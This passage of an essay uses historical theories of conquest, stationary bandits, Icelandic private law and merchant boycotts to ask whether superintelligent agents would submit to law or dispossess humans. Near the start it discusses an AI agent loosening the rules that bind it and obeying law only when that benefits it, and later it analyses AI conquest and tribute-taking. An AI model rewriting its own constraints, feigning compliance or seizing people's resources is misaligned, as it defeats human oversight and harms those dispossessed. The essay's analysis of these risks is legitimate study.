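But AI agents are also beginning to write law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water-meter law that ChatGPT had drafted. The constitution Anthropic uses to guide the behavior of its Claude models lists several of those models among its authors. Kolt warns that an agent may loosen the rules that bind it if it can influence them, and that the same underlying model might both draft a law and judge cases under it, making the same errors in each.

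Kolt also describes how law could stop working for humans without anyone abolishing it. AIs could change rules faster than people can learn them, give judgments in a language only AIs understand, or demand precautions no human could take. For example, a rule might give every landowner one second to contest a claim. The rule would be general, public and clear, and a court could apply it impartially to A, B and a farmer. A and B would answer in time, and the farmer would lose his land. So even an honest rule of law among superintelligences, with no special rule against humans, could dispossess them. The farmer could employ an AI lawyer, but he would have to trust work he couldn't check.

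Kolt thinks the rights Salib and Goldstein propose could speed this up. Corporations got legal rights because they were useful, and some have since used their power to shape the law against the public interest. AIs with the right to own property and form organisations might do the same more quickly.

If AIs regarded the law as binding on them, it could protect humans who were neither strong nor useful to them. Kolt draws here on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished people who only predict what will happen if they break a rule from people who use the rule to judge their own conduct. An agent of the second kind would leave the farmer his land even if nobody could punish the agent for taking it, and might also refuse to exploit a rule's unintended effects. Kolt doubts that anyone yet knows how to build such an agent, or how to distinguish it from one that obeys only when obeying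 benefits it.

It would also narrow the gap between Hanson and the experts he criticised. An agent that obeys the law when dealing with people who can't enforce it does so because of its values. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* made a similar point, asking why people who could build robots to value obeying the law would not give them other good values too.

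## The historical record: states made by war and conquest

Hobbes thought that a sovereign could come to power by agreement or by conquest. The evidence from large societies is mostly of conquest. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) writes that nobody has found a large society whose members obtained order by agreeing to it. Several theories trace governments back to people who used violence to take things from others. The theories differ on why violence sometimes produced a government and sometimes only more violence.

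### When the losers can't leave

War alone can't explain states, since people have fought wars in many places where no state emerged. *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro, 1970) compares the Amazon basin with the narrow valleys of coastal Peru to find what else is needed.

Amazonian villages usually lay at least ten miles apart, with unused forest between them. They often fought for revenge, women or prestige, but rarely for land. A defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before. War therefore scattered the villages and kept them independent.

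Peru's coastal valleys were enclosed by desert, mountains and sea. Villages multiplied until they had filled the good land, and then they began to fight over it. The losers had nowhere to go, so if the victors let them stay, they had to pay tribute and sometimes lost their independence altogether. Villages grew into chiefdoms in this way, chiefdoms conquered one another until one ruled each valley, and the resulting kingdoms fought in turn until the Incas ruled them all. The Incas made a policy of trying persuasion first, and many smaller states gave in to the threat of force without a battle.

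How much a victor can demand depends on what the loser could get elsewhere. Suppose a village grows 100 units of food a year. If the villagers could flee and still grow 90, they will leave before they give up more than 10 in tribute. If guarding them would take 15 units, the victor would lose food by ruling them. But if the only free land would yield 20 units, the victor can take up to 80.

Barriers other than deserts can keep people from leaving. Along the Amazon itself, yearly floods left strips of very fertile soil, and Carneiro thinks that villages there submitted to chiefs because they didn't want to lose the river. Neighbours can also block the way out. Among the Yanomamö, who live in open rainforest, the central villages are surrounded by others. They fight more than the outlying villages, are larger, and have stronger headmen.

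Carneiro admits that he inferred his account of Peruvian history. In *The Circumscription Theory* (2012), he later attributed the rise in conquest largely to population pressure. Testart (2012), in *Comment on R. L. Carneiro's Article on the Origin of the State*, objects that theorists of this kind never ask what a state is. His own answer starts from Max Weber's idea of a legal monopoly of violence. The objection is a little unfair, because Carneiro's original article defines the state as a central government over many communities that can tax, conscript and enforce laws. But his theory explains why losers obey much better than it explains why anyone would come to see the victor's orders as law.

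### The arithmetic of the stationary bandit

Olson got his idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord who controlled part of China in the 1920s. Feng used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large force led by one known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he lived off the population too.

A roving bandit like White Wolf takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A stationary bandit like Feng keeps the other thieves out and takes only part of what people make, because he wants them to make more next year. Suppose a district would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers its output by one unit:

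| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's take | What subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking 50%. His subjects would much prefer 20%, but even 50% leaves them far better off than a succession of robbers who take everything.

The same selfish ruler will pay for some public works. At a tax rate of 50%, he receives half of any extra output, so he will spend 10 units on a canal that raises output by 30, because he gets 15 back. If the canal would raise output by only 15, he won't build it, because he would get back just 7.5, even though the district as a whole would gain.

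A ruling group that also earns its own living takes less than one that lives on taxes alone. If the group produces a third of the district's output and pays the same tax as everyone else, high taxes shrink its own earnings, so its best rate falls from 50% to 25%. If it produces half or more, it does best not to tax for its own gain at all. Olson uses this reasoning to explain why a democratic majority would take less than a dictator. It also suggests that humans would be safer under a superintelligence that earned most of its energy in an economy it shared with them than under one that lived on tribute.

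All of this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 units and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects 20 more years in power gains more by taxing the mill, while one who expects five gains more by seizing it. A ruler with no interest in next year has the incentives of a roving bandit. A ruler may promise never to seize anything, but no court can hold him to it. Olson thinks subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that hereditary succession was useful because it gave kings a reason to care about the years after their deaths. Even so, he finds no long unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

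Thompson's superintelligence, which taxes humans instead of robbing them, is a stationary bandit with a very long life. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But ranchers also slaughter their cattle, so the comparison is less comforting than he seems to intend.

### War, taxes and protection in Europe

A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people to reduce it. Tilly (1985) argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that many European governments ran protection rackets in this sense, because their own wars and tax collectors were often among the worst threats their subjects faced.

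Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, gives the example of a prince who collects 75 million pounds in taxes and spends 50 million on holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects in line. The other 25 million is tribute, which he keeps. A merchant may still benefit. If he pays 10 pounds for safe access to markets and his foreign competitors pay 15 for the same access, he has a 5-pound advantage over them.

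In Tilly's account, lords built states without intending to, by fighting wars. A lord fought his neighbours to protect or enlarge his territory. War required men, food and money, so he took them from the people he controlled. To collect them regularly, he had to disarm local rivals, and he needed clerks, police and courts. With these he could raise more money and fight larger wars. A state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear. In 1522 King Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants to pay for a war. By 1715 borrowing for war had raised the royal debt to about 3 billion francs, or some 18 years of revenue.

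Before the French Revolution, every European government ruled through local magnates, who had wide powers of their own and, early on, often had private armies. Kings needed these armies to fight wars but couldn't feel safe while they existed. The Tudors in England and Cardinal Richelieu in France worked for decades to pull down the great lords' castles. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Some of the institutions that later restrained rulers therefore began partly as concessions made to pay for wars.

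Tilly borrows a definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. Under this definition, a ruler's legitimacy depends more on whether other power holders will back his decisions than on whether the people he rules consent. The definition would apply to A and B unchanged, and it would leave humans out.

Tilly calls the essay a sketch and admits that it brings "no evidence worthy of the name". He is also wary of simple explanations based on weapons. The economic historian Richard Bean had argued that cannon favoured large states by making small forts useless. Tilly replies that new kinds of fortress soon cancelled much of cannon's advantage, and that the growing importance of naval war could have favoured small maritime powers such as the Dutch Republic.

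### Testing warfare against other explanations

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, compared the main theories using Seshat, a databank on past societies. They used 373 societies from 35 regions, dating from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. For each century they recorded a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They then tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 candidate features to find which features in one century best predicted these three measures in the next.

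The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of all three. Other military technology, productive farming and a long history of farming also helped. Irrigation, markets, social classes and reliance on cereals had no consistent effect. In the equation for size, a society is about twice as large a century after iron and cavalry arrive as it would otherwise have been. Across Eurasia, the first very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

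*Rise of the war machines*, which also uses Seshat, makes it less likely that large states led to better weapons rather than the other way around. It finds that world population, contact between regions, iron and horse riding predicted advances in military technology, while the size and sophistication of individual states did not play a major role. Stateless herders on the steppe were the first to fight on horseback.

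This evidence has limits. Turchin and colleagues use weapons and armour as a stand-in for the intensity of war, although they report that the two are closely related. Their results are mainly about how societies grew, less about how the first governments began, and they don't measure whether any ruler obeyed the law. According to a review, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity draw on the Seshat databank, so a mistake in it could affect most of this literature. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* also describes many societies that shrank or became simpler, though increases in complexity were more common.

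Simulations offer another test. *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates states fighting over a map of Africa and Eurasia as military technology spreads outwards from the steppe. The model accounts for about 65% of the variation in where large states stood between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) presents a more detailed model in which states also collapse. To match the record, Bennett had to include several specific advances in weapons and farming in specific regions. With such additions, a good match shows that conquest could have produced the historical pattern, but is weaker evidence that it did.

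In *On the Origins of the State* (2020), the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra observed this process directly by studying armed groups in eastern Congo after the prices of two minerals rose sharply. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When its price rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, protected them and taxed their output. Gold is easy to hide, so when its price rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings and set up taxes and simple administrations there. Households were better off on average with such a group than without one. These findings are close to what Olson's theory predicts, and the difference between the minerals is hard to explain as a general effect of wealth. In later work with Soeren Henn and others, he found that when a military operation stopped rebels from taxing villages, the rebels went back to plundering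 them.

Crops differ in much the same way as coltan and gold. Cereals ripen all at once and people have to store them, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Farmers can leave cassava in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference, rather than a food surplus, produced the first hierarchies. Across several datasets, they found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy and that more productive land had no similar effect. Turchin and colleagues instead found an effect of productivity but not of cereals, perhaps partly because they looked at growth from one century to the next, often in societies that already had a hierarchy. Both studies are compatible with rulers having begun by taking what others produced.

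The one serious rival to all these theories came from the historian Karl Wittfogel, who thought that farmers in dry regions had merged their villages voluntarily to build large irrigation works. Carneiro rejected this idea because states in Mesopotamia and China seemed to be older than their large canal systems. Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023) revived a version of it in *The Economic Origins of Government*, using places in southern Iraq where rivers had changed course. When a river moved away, farmers could no longer water their fields separately and needed shared canals. The dry land was also less attractive to anyone who wanted to live off its farmers. More governments formed in these places, along with canals and payments of tribute, whereas fewer should have formed if governments began as robbery.

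This is the best historical evidence that governments can begin because people need one. It doesn't show that everyone agreed to the terms, and the tribute suggests that some people soon did better than others. For A and B, an equivalent would be a project neither could complete alone, such as moving a star out of danger. Two agents that could each build whatever they wanted would need such a government much less.

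### How rulers came under law

A stationary bandit has no reason to appoint a judge who can overrule him, and whoever overthrows him has a strong incentive to take his place. Olson therefore thinks that law binding the ruler begins by accident, when a conflict leaves several armed groups and none can defeat the rest.

That isn't enough, because each leader might become the dictator of a smaller territory. The groups also have to live mixed together, or be too weak to survive apart. If the groups can neither conquer one another nor separate, their leaders can either keep fighting to no purpose or share power. Once the leaders share power, they all gain from making contracts with one another, and so from a court that none of them controls.

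England is Olson's main example. Its civil wars in the 1640s produced no lasting winner. The restored Stuart kings might have become absolute rulers, but they made so many enemies that groups normally opposed to one another united to remove them in 1688. None of the victors was strong enough to rule alone, and none wanted the new monarchs, William and Mary, to do so. They agreed on a Parliament that included them all. An independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights gave each some protection against the others.

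Douglass North and Barry Weingast had made a related argument in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), that limits on the king's power made his promises to repay loans believable. Earlier kings had forced their subjects to lend and had often failed to repay on time. After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament had shown that it could replace him. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 because people were now willing to lend.

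Critics doubt that confidence changed so quickly. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, found no sign in private rates of return that property became safer after 1688. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the British government kept paying high and unstable interest for decades. A simpler explanation for the borrowing, which also fits Tilly's account, is that England was fighting an expensive war for most of those nine years and needed the money. These are good objections to the claim that a new constitution reassured lenders almost at once, but they do much less to weaken Olson's claim about why nobody managed to become an absolute ruler.

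The law of 1689 protected those who had taken part in the bargain, and few people could vote. According to Olson, other groups gained the vote gradually, because those who already had it profited from dealing with them and would have lost by suppressing them. If humans lived under a settlement between A and B, A and B might not profit from dealing with them or lose anything by suppressing them.

### How much carries over to superintelligences

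Conquest doesn't depend on anything peculiar to humans. If A and B want the same resources, A is stronger, and B can't escape, B has the same choices as the defeated village. It is less clear whether B could escape. If it can reach another star, the galaxy may be more like the Amazon than like Peru, and wars would spread the agents out without uniting them. But A might catch B on the way, and each star that an agent claims leaves the next loser with one fewer place to go. Neighbors can block escape even when there is open land farther away, as they do for Yanomamö villages in the middle of their territory, although the forest has plenty of room at its edges.

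What happens after a conquest depends much more on human traits. The Peruvian victors spared a defeated village because they wanted its food and needed the villagers to grow it. A might be able to run B's factories with copies of itself, and would then gain little from keeping B as a subject. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to enslave anyone, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to be worth guarding. Hunter-gatherers could leave a neighbouring band alone, but a superintelligence with no use for its neighbours might still want their land.

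The concessions that Tilly describes have the same weakness. Kings made them because soldiers, lenders and taxpayers could refuse to cooperate, but an agent whose copies do all its fighting and work depends on none of these groups. In Olson's model, the agent's patience would benefit its subjects. But Olson also notes that when dictators fall, the cause is often a succession crisis, and the subjects of an ageless ruler would never get that chance to be rid of it.

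States also fought many wars, each of which could eliminate badly organised ones. If 64 equal villages conquered one another in pairs, one state would rule them all after six rounds, with the losers eliminated in each round. A and B may fight only one round, which is too few for selection to favour good government. A future with hundreds of agents spread over many stars would be more like the historical record, provided that no early winner took everything.

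Even successful conquerors usually had to work slowly and through other people, which gave their rivals time to combine. Technology was part of the reason. In 1778, at least four chiefdoms shared the Hawaiian islands. Turchin and colleagues recount that soon after Western weapons arrived, one ruler, Kamehameha, used them to take control of the whole archipelago. A sudden discovery by A could end a balance of power in much the same way.

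While such a balance lasts, the English route to law applies better to superintelligent agents than the other routes do, because the parties don't have to be human. There only have to be several of them, unable to defeat one another or live apart. On this reasoning, A and B would be more likely to accept a common court if their machines were mixed together throughout the star system than if each held its own planets.

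Olson's theory also implies that small groups are more likely than large ones to set up a peaceful order. Suppose doing so takes 30 units of resources and yields 100, shared equally. One of two agents would get 50, so it would gain even if it supplied all 30 itself. One of ten would get 10 and would rather wait for someone else to contribute, and in a population of a million hardly anyone has a reason to contribute. Olson thinks this is why bands of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers, which contain only a few families, can keep order by consensus, often without a chief. A and B would have no trouble with freeloaders. But each would have half a star system, whereas members of a band have little worth conquering.

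## The historical record: law and order without a common ruler

Some groups much larger and richer than hunter-gatherer bands have also kept a degree of order without a common ruler. Anarcho-capitalists most often cite the example of medieval Iceland.

### Private justice in Iceland

Norse settlers began to arrive in Iceland around 870, and until 1262 they had no king, army or police. They did have courts and a national assembly that met every summer. The only public official, the Lawspeaker, had no power to enforce anything, according to *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (Gogłoza, 2018). Chieftains made the laws and appointed the judges. A chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir.

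A free farmer chose his chieftain and could leave him for another by declaring it in front of witnesses. Chieftains needed followers to be useful in a lawsuit, so they tried to win farmers over with gifts, feasts and help in disputes. A chieftain who lost too many followers might have to sell his chieftaincy.

Medieval Iceland had no public prosecutors, so the victim or his family brought the case. Even for a killing, the usual penalty was a payment to the family. A man who refused to pay could be outlawed, and anyone was then free to kill him. In a 1979 essay, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*, Friedman stressed that victims could transfer their claims. Suppose a poor farmer has a claim to 100 ounces of silver against a rich neighbour but only a 10% chance of collecting it, while a man with more fighters and friends would have an 80% chance. If that man buys the claim for 40 ounces,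 the farmer gets four times what it was worth to him, and the buyer still gains 40 ounces on average. But nobody would buy a claim against a man too powerful for any buyer to collect from.

The law sometimes prevented serious fighting. Antonsson, in *History*, recounts how Christian and pagan factions confronted each other at Iceland's assembly in 999 or 1000. They let the Lawspeaker decide, and he ruled that all Icelanders should be baptised but that pagans could still sacrifice in secret, though they soon lost this right. Outside pressure helped, since the king of Norway had arrested every prominent Icelander he could find in his country.

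Few Icelanders could choose their chieftain. Gogłoza reports that in the early twelfth century, about 4,560 of roughly 60,000 Icelanders were farmers with full rights. Most of the others were labourers and dependants. The law required adults without a farm to join a household, which they could arrange on only four days a year. It then counted them as followers of the chieftain the head of the household had chosen.

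Critics also point out that Iceland was poor. Geloso and Leeson, in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, reply that the fair comparison is with European states of the same period. They find no sign in data on height, wages and population growth that people in those states lived better. The evidence is very thin. One Icelandic sample has six skeletons. The estimated wage for an Icelandic man is 48 grams of silver a year, against 311 in England, so the wage comparison depends on how much cheaper goods were in Iceland.

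### Two readings of Iceland's collapse

Iceland's surviving law books provide for 39 chieftaincies. By the early thirteenth century a handful of families held most of them. From about 1220 the leading families fought one another for control and sought support from the king of Norway. By the late 1250s three men held all the chieftaincies. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to pay the king taxes, and he guaranteed them shipping and trade. His new law codes banned feuds and nearly all private prosecution.

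On one reading, outsiders ruined a stable system in Iceland. In 1096 or 1097 the country adopted a church tax of 1% of a farmer's wealth each year. Half went to the owners of local churches, many of whom were chieftains. A chieftain with this income had less reason to please his followers. The Norwegian king then played the leading families off against one another. Antonsson doubts that church income was the main cause, because churches also cost their owners money.

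On the other reading, the system caused its own collapse. Nothing stopped a family from collecting chieftaincies, and once it held every chieftaincy in a region, farmers there had no rival chieftain to join. Durrenberger (1988) argues that Iceland had a ruling class but no state to support it, and that this could not last. The chieftains needed imported luxuries to maintain their position, and they gave up their chieftaincies to get them.

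Historians disagree about when the concentration began. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson estimates that there were 50 to 60 chieftaincies until the middle of the eleventh century and fewer and fewer after that, which would mean the decline started before the church tax. Gunnar Karlsson thinks that a system of 36 to 39 chieftaincies lasted for most of the period, which fits better with a shock from outside. Karlsson's reading seems more likely overall, because even the king's influence depended on chieftains who wanted his help against their rivals.

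The fighting was not especially deadly for a medieval war. Friedman estimated that in its last fifty years or so it killed about the same share of the population each year as murder did in the United States when he was writing. Iceland Review (2016) mentions historians who consider "civil wars" an overstatement and doubt that the earlier centuries were peaceful.

### Why a boycott needed an organisation

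Medieval rulers wanted to tax foreign merchants, but they were tempted to rob them or let their subjects do it. In Boston, England, around 1241, a quarrel over one unpaid loan ended with English merchants beating and robbing all the Flemish traders in town. Merchants could rarely fight back, because stone castles gave defenders a large advantage, but they could stay away.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds arose so that rulers could credibly promise merchants safety. A later version of the argument, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why a cheated merchant's refusal to come back is not enough to deter a ruler once trade has grown.

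Suppose that n merchants bring a city trade worth 200n − n² a year. Each extra merchant adds less than the one before, and the hundredth adds only 1. The city taxes trade at 7% and spends 6% on protecting the merchants, so it keeps 1%. If it leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves the cost of protecting him but may lose his trade in later years. With a discount factor of 0.9:

| Merchants trading | City's gain from cheating one | Future revenue lost if only he leaves |
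|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 25 | 10.5 | 13.6 |

With 100 merchants, the city gains by cheating any one of them. But if all 100 would leave together in response, it would lose 900 in future revenue, more than the 600 it could save by cheating every one of them.

But a boycott gives merchants a reason to break it. If all but 50 stay away, each of the 50 is valuable enough for the city to treat him honestly, so they can trade safely. The city could therefore cheat 50 merchants, save 300, and lose only 225 in future revenue. To prevent this, a guild had to be able to punish its own members. Many guilds controlled trade in their home towns, so expulsion was expensive. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a guild expelled any merchant who ignored its ban on a town, and anyone who then did business with him paid a fine.

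German merchants won lasting better treatment in Bruges only after their towns could punish members that refused to join a boycott. In 1280 they and the other foreign merchants moved their trade to another town, and after two years Bruges promised to treat them all better. It kept its promise to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans, whose local office had no power over merchants back home. In 1284 German towns stopped food shipments to Norway, and when Bremen refused to take part, the others shut its merchants out of their offices abroad. With this power over their members, the Germans boycotted Bruges from 1307 to 1309 without the other foreigners and won. They boycotted the city again in 1358. Bruges tried to buy off Cologne, but Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in in 1360.

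Rulers often helped foreign merchants organise, which makes sense if the guilds made the rulers' promises believable. After Genoa signed a security agreement with the ruler of North Africa in 1161, its trade there more than doubled, although the agreement cut customs fees only slightly.

Merchants also had to know who had cheated. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) argues that private judges could let traders rely on reputation in a community too large for them to know one another's records. In the model, a trader asks the judge whether a new partner has ignored an earlier ruling, and refuses to deal with him if he has.

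Guilds later used their power against competitors. The Hansa, a league of German towns, crushed rival groups of traders even when the rivals were more efficient. Cowen and Sutter treat such behaviour as support for their side of the cartel debate. In the model in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011), guilds don't need to punish their own members, but they do need to be able to limit membership. If that is right, keeping others out was part of how guilds protected trade from the start. The question matters beyond medieval history because *Social Capital and Collusion* traces several modern writers' praise of guilds to the 1994 model.

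As states grew, they took over the protection of their merchants abroad. Some guilds survived for centuries as monopolies.

### Selling to robbers on credit

A boycott works against a ruler who stays in one place while his victims can go elsewhere. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, studies the reverse case. In the late nineteenth century, caravans from the coast of west central Africa travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax. They often had 70 or 80 members and controlled the supply of guns. The inland villagers could neither run away nor win a fight, and they and the caravans shared no government.

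They could decide how much to keep in store. These numbers for the caravan's payoff fit Leeson's model:

| What the village does | Caravan stays home | Caravan trades | Caravan plunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a large stock | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Keeps little and trades on the spot | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Keeps little and sells on credit | 5 | 8δ | 4 |

A caravan robs a village that has a large stock of goods, and stays home if the village keeps little and sells only what it has. With credit, the caravan hands over cloth, tobacco or alcohol now and comes back later for ivory that the villagers have yet to collect. Since it can't steal that ivory in advance, a caravan that values the future enough (a discount factor δ above 0.625) prefers to trade. The villagers have a reason to deliver because the caravan would plunder them if they didn't. Caravans also wanted their debtors alive and able to work,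 which gave them a reason to protect those debtors from other caravans.

Some villages held their wealth in cattle or slaves, which they could not leave uncollected in the forest. If this wealth raised a caravan's gain from plunder to 6, only caravans with a discount factor above 0.75 would trade. Leeson argues that these villages charged every willing trader a tribute, which made up for what other caravans stole. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 would pay up to 1.2 for permission to trade.

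Leeson's evidence comes from about 20 European travellers. They rarely mention such credit before 1850, when slaves were the main export, but often mention it afterwards, as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves. This fits his account, although the new exports could have encouraged credit for other reasons, such as the time needed to harvest them. By the end of the century, legal exports from inland producers through Angola alone were worth nearly $4 million a year. The trade continued until European powers conquered the region in the decades around 1900.

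Thompson's superintelligence follows this model by paying humans in advance. But A and B want energy and matter, which, like the cattle, are already there to take. Even peaceful trade between villages and caravans did not help the slaves, who were among the goods for sale.

### States since 1945

Sovereign states are the nearest thing in history to powerful agents with no ruler above them. They used to take land from one another regularly. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro calculate in *The Internationalists* (2017) that between 1816 and 1928 the average state had a 1.33% chance each year of losing territory to conquest, or about once in a human lifetime. After 1948 the rate fell to about once or twice in a thousand years. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months.

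States still used force. The Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 without annexing either. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to take over whole states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained much more common than earlier studies had reported. The attacker typically seizes a small, thinly defended area and hopes that the victim won't go to war over it.

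Nuclear weapons are one explanation for the decline. War between nuclear-armed states would be ruinous, and a victim with nuclear weapons can retaliate even after losing its army. This probably did much to prevent a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. But it doesn't explain why states without nuclear weapons also stopped conquering one another, and Britain's nuclear weapons didn't deter Argentina from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982.

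Trade may have made conquest less profitable, since an invader can seize an oil field more easily than the skills of a workforce. But European states traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war. This explanation also gives little reason to expect peace between A and B, because a captured star would be more like an oil field than a workforce.

Others, such as Hathaway and Shapiro, credit international law. They emphasise a 1928 treaty in which most states renounced war, after which conquest no longer gave the victor a recognised title to the land. The United Nations Charter of 1945 then banned the use of force against any state's territory. The Charter system falls short of the rule of law because the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq without the Council's authorisation,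 and no court could stop them.

The last common explanation is American dominance. The United States protects dozens of allies and led the coalition that freed Kuwait. But conquest was already rare during the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, though each kept some order among its own allies. These explanations are hard to separate because nuclear weapons, the Charter, American alliances and a new trading system all arrived within a few years.

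The peace among great powers may also be partly luck. If wars between them broke out at random, once every 40 years on average, there would be about a 14% chance of 80 years without one. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, estimated in 2018 that the quiet since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from earlier fluctuations. His test used only the record of wars, so it didn't take into account any reasons to think that nuclear weapons changed the odds.

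Recent events suggest that the norm against conquest is weakening. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. The United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020, and in January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out force to gain Greenland or the Panama Canal. But 143 states voted at the United Nations to reject Russia's 2022 annexations, with only five against, and many of the 143 armed Ukraine or sanctioned Russia. These measures did not make Russia withdraw, whereas the coalition's army had forced Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

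If peace depends on what everyone expects, a few successful conquests could do a good deal to weaken it. In a 2013 post on Econlib, Caplan imagines a Swedish leader who loses an election and proposes to keep power by force. His supporters would think him mad, though a thousand years ago they might have joined him. The same reasoning suggests that conquest would seem less mad to a state's leaders once they had seen others succeed at it.

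### Which cases reach the record

Historians mostly know about stateless orders that lasted long enough to leave laws, sagas or trade records. Suppose 100 stateless orders begin, and each has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year. About eight would last fifty years. Someone who studied only those eight might conclude that law without a ruler is usually durable, even though half of the original 100 had collapsed within 14 years.

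The record is also biased in the other direction. States now cover almost all land, but some stateless orders ended because a larger neighbour absorbed them, not because their members couldn't keep the peace. The African trade ended that way, and Norway had a large part in the end of Iceland's independence. This danger matters less if A and B have no stronger neighbour, but it would matter a great deal if a larger agent arrived from another star.

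Cato Unbound's *The Relevance of Anarchy, Again* summarises the economist Dani Rodrik's objection that "self-enforcing agreements" don't scale up, and that markets work best where the state reaches furthest. This is a strong objection to running a modern economy like medieval Iceland, but a weaker one when applied to a few superintelligences. There are only about 200 states, and they deal with one another without a common ruler, even those with enormous economies.

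### Numbers, reputation and exit

When there are few parties, they can organise against a cheat more easily, but his victims have fewer alternatives to turn to. An Icelandic farmer had a real choice of chieftain when there were 39 chieftaincies, but very little when there were three. The German towns had the opposite problem, since each was too small for Bruges to miss its trade, and they gained protection only by acting together. Five or ten superintelligences of similar strength might be enough to punish one attacker and still leave weaker parties some choice between them.

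Reputation did little by itself in these cases. Everyone in Bruges could see the city was cheating the Germans, but the city kept doing it until the Germans could hurt it. A superintelligence might learn of every broken promise at once and still ignore it unless the others were willing to lose something by refusing to deal with the offender.

People could protect themselves by leaving if they had something valuable to take with them. Merchants took their goods elsewhere, and Icelandic farmers took their support in court to another chieftain. African villagers could not leave, but they could refuse to gather ivory. Icelandic labourers had little that a chieftain wanted, and humans whose work was worth nothing to A or B would be in much the same position.

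## Laboratory experiments with people who start without law

Medieval Iceland and Bruges differed in too many ways for anyone to be sure which differences mattered, and nobody can rerun their histories. Economists have tried to get around this by paying people to play games of production and theft. They change only one or two rules between versions and have several groups play each version.

Some early experiments tested the contest models directly. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes one from 1998, in which Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith had pairs of players divide their resources between producing and taking. Players produced less when taking became more effective, much as the guns-and-butter model predicts. Under some rules, the poorer player also partly caught up with the richer one.

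### Producers and predators

Duffy and Kim's experiment put ten University of Pittsburgh students in a group for 30 rounds. In each round, every player chose to be a producer or a predator, which the instructions called Type B and Type A. Producers chose how much of their time to spend guarding what they made, and the average of their choices applied to them all. Predators shared whatever the guarding failed to protect.

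Under the payoff formula, a producer earns D/3.4 times as much as a predator, where D is the hours that producers spend guarding for each hour they spend producing. Predators therefore earn more when producers guard for 70% of their time (D = 2.3), and producers earn more when they guard for 80% (D = 4). But if nobody steals, producers gain nothing by guarding, so they have a reason to do less of it, which makes theft profitable again. In the predicted equilibrium, seven players steal, and the other three spend 70% of their time guarding and 30% producing. Each predator earns $0.60 a round and each producer $0.41. A producer who switched to theft would earn only $0.38, because an eighth predator would leave less for everyone.

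Three groups played this way. Three others had an eleventh player, "the agent", who set the guarding level for all producers before anyone else chose, and who earned the same as a producer. The agent should choose 80%, after which nobody gains by stealing and everyone earns $1.20. The observed figures are averages over the last ten rounds:

| | No agent, predicted | No agent, observed | Agent, predicted | Agent, observed |
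|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators out of ten | 7 | slightly over 7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Time spent guarding | 70% | 56% | 80% | 79% |

The groups without an agent varied a lot. In one, guarding averaged 29% in the last ten rounds, and twice in the session all ten players chose to steal, so there was nothing to take. In another, a single student produced in each of the last ten rounds and guarded 90% of the time on average, which helped raise the group's average to 70%.

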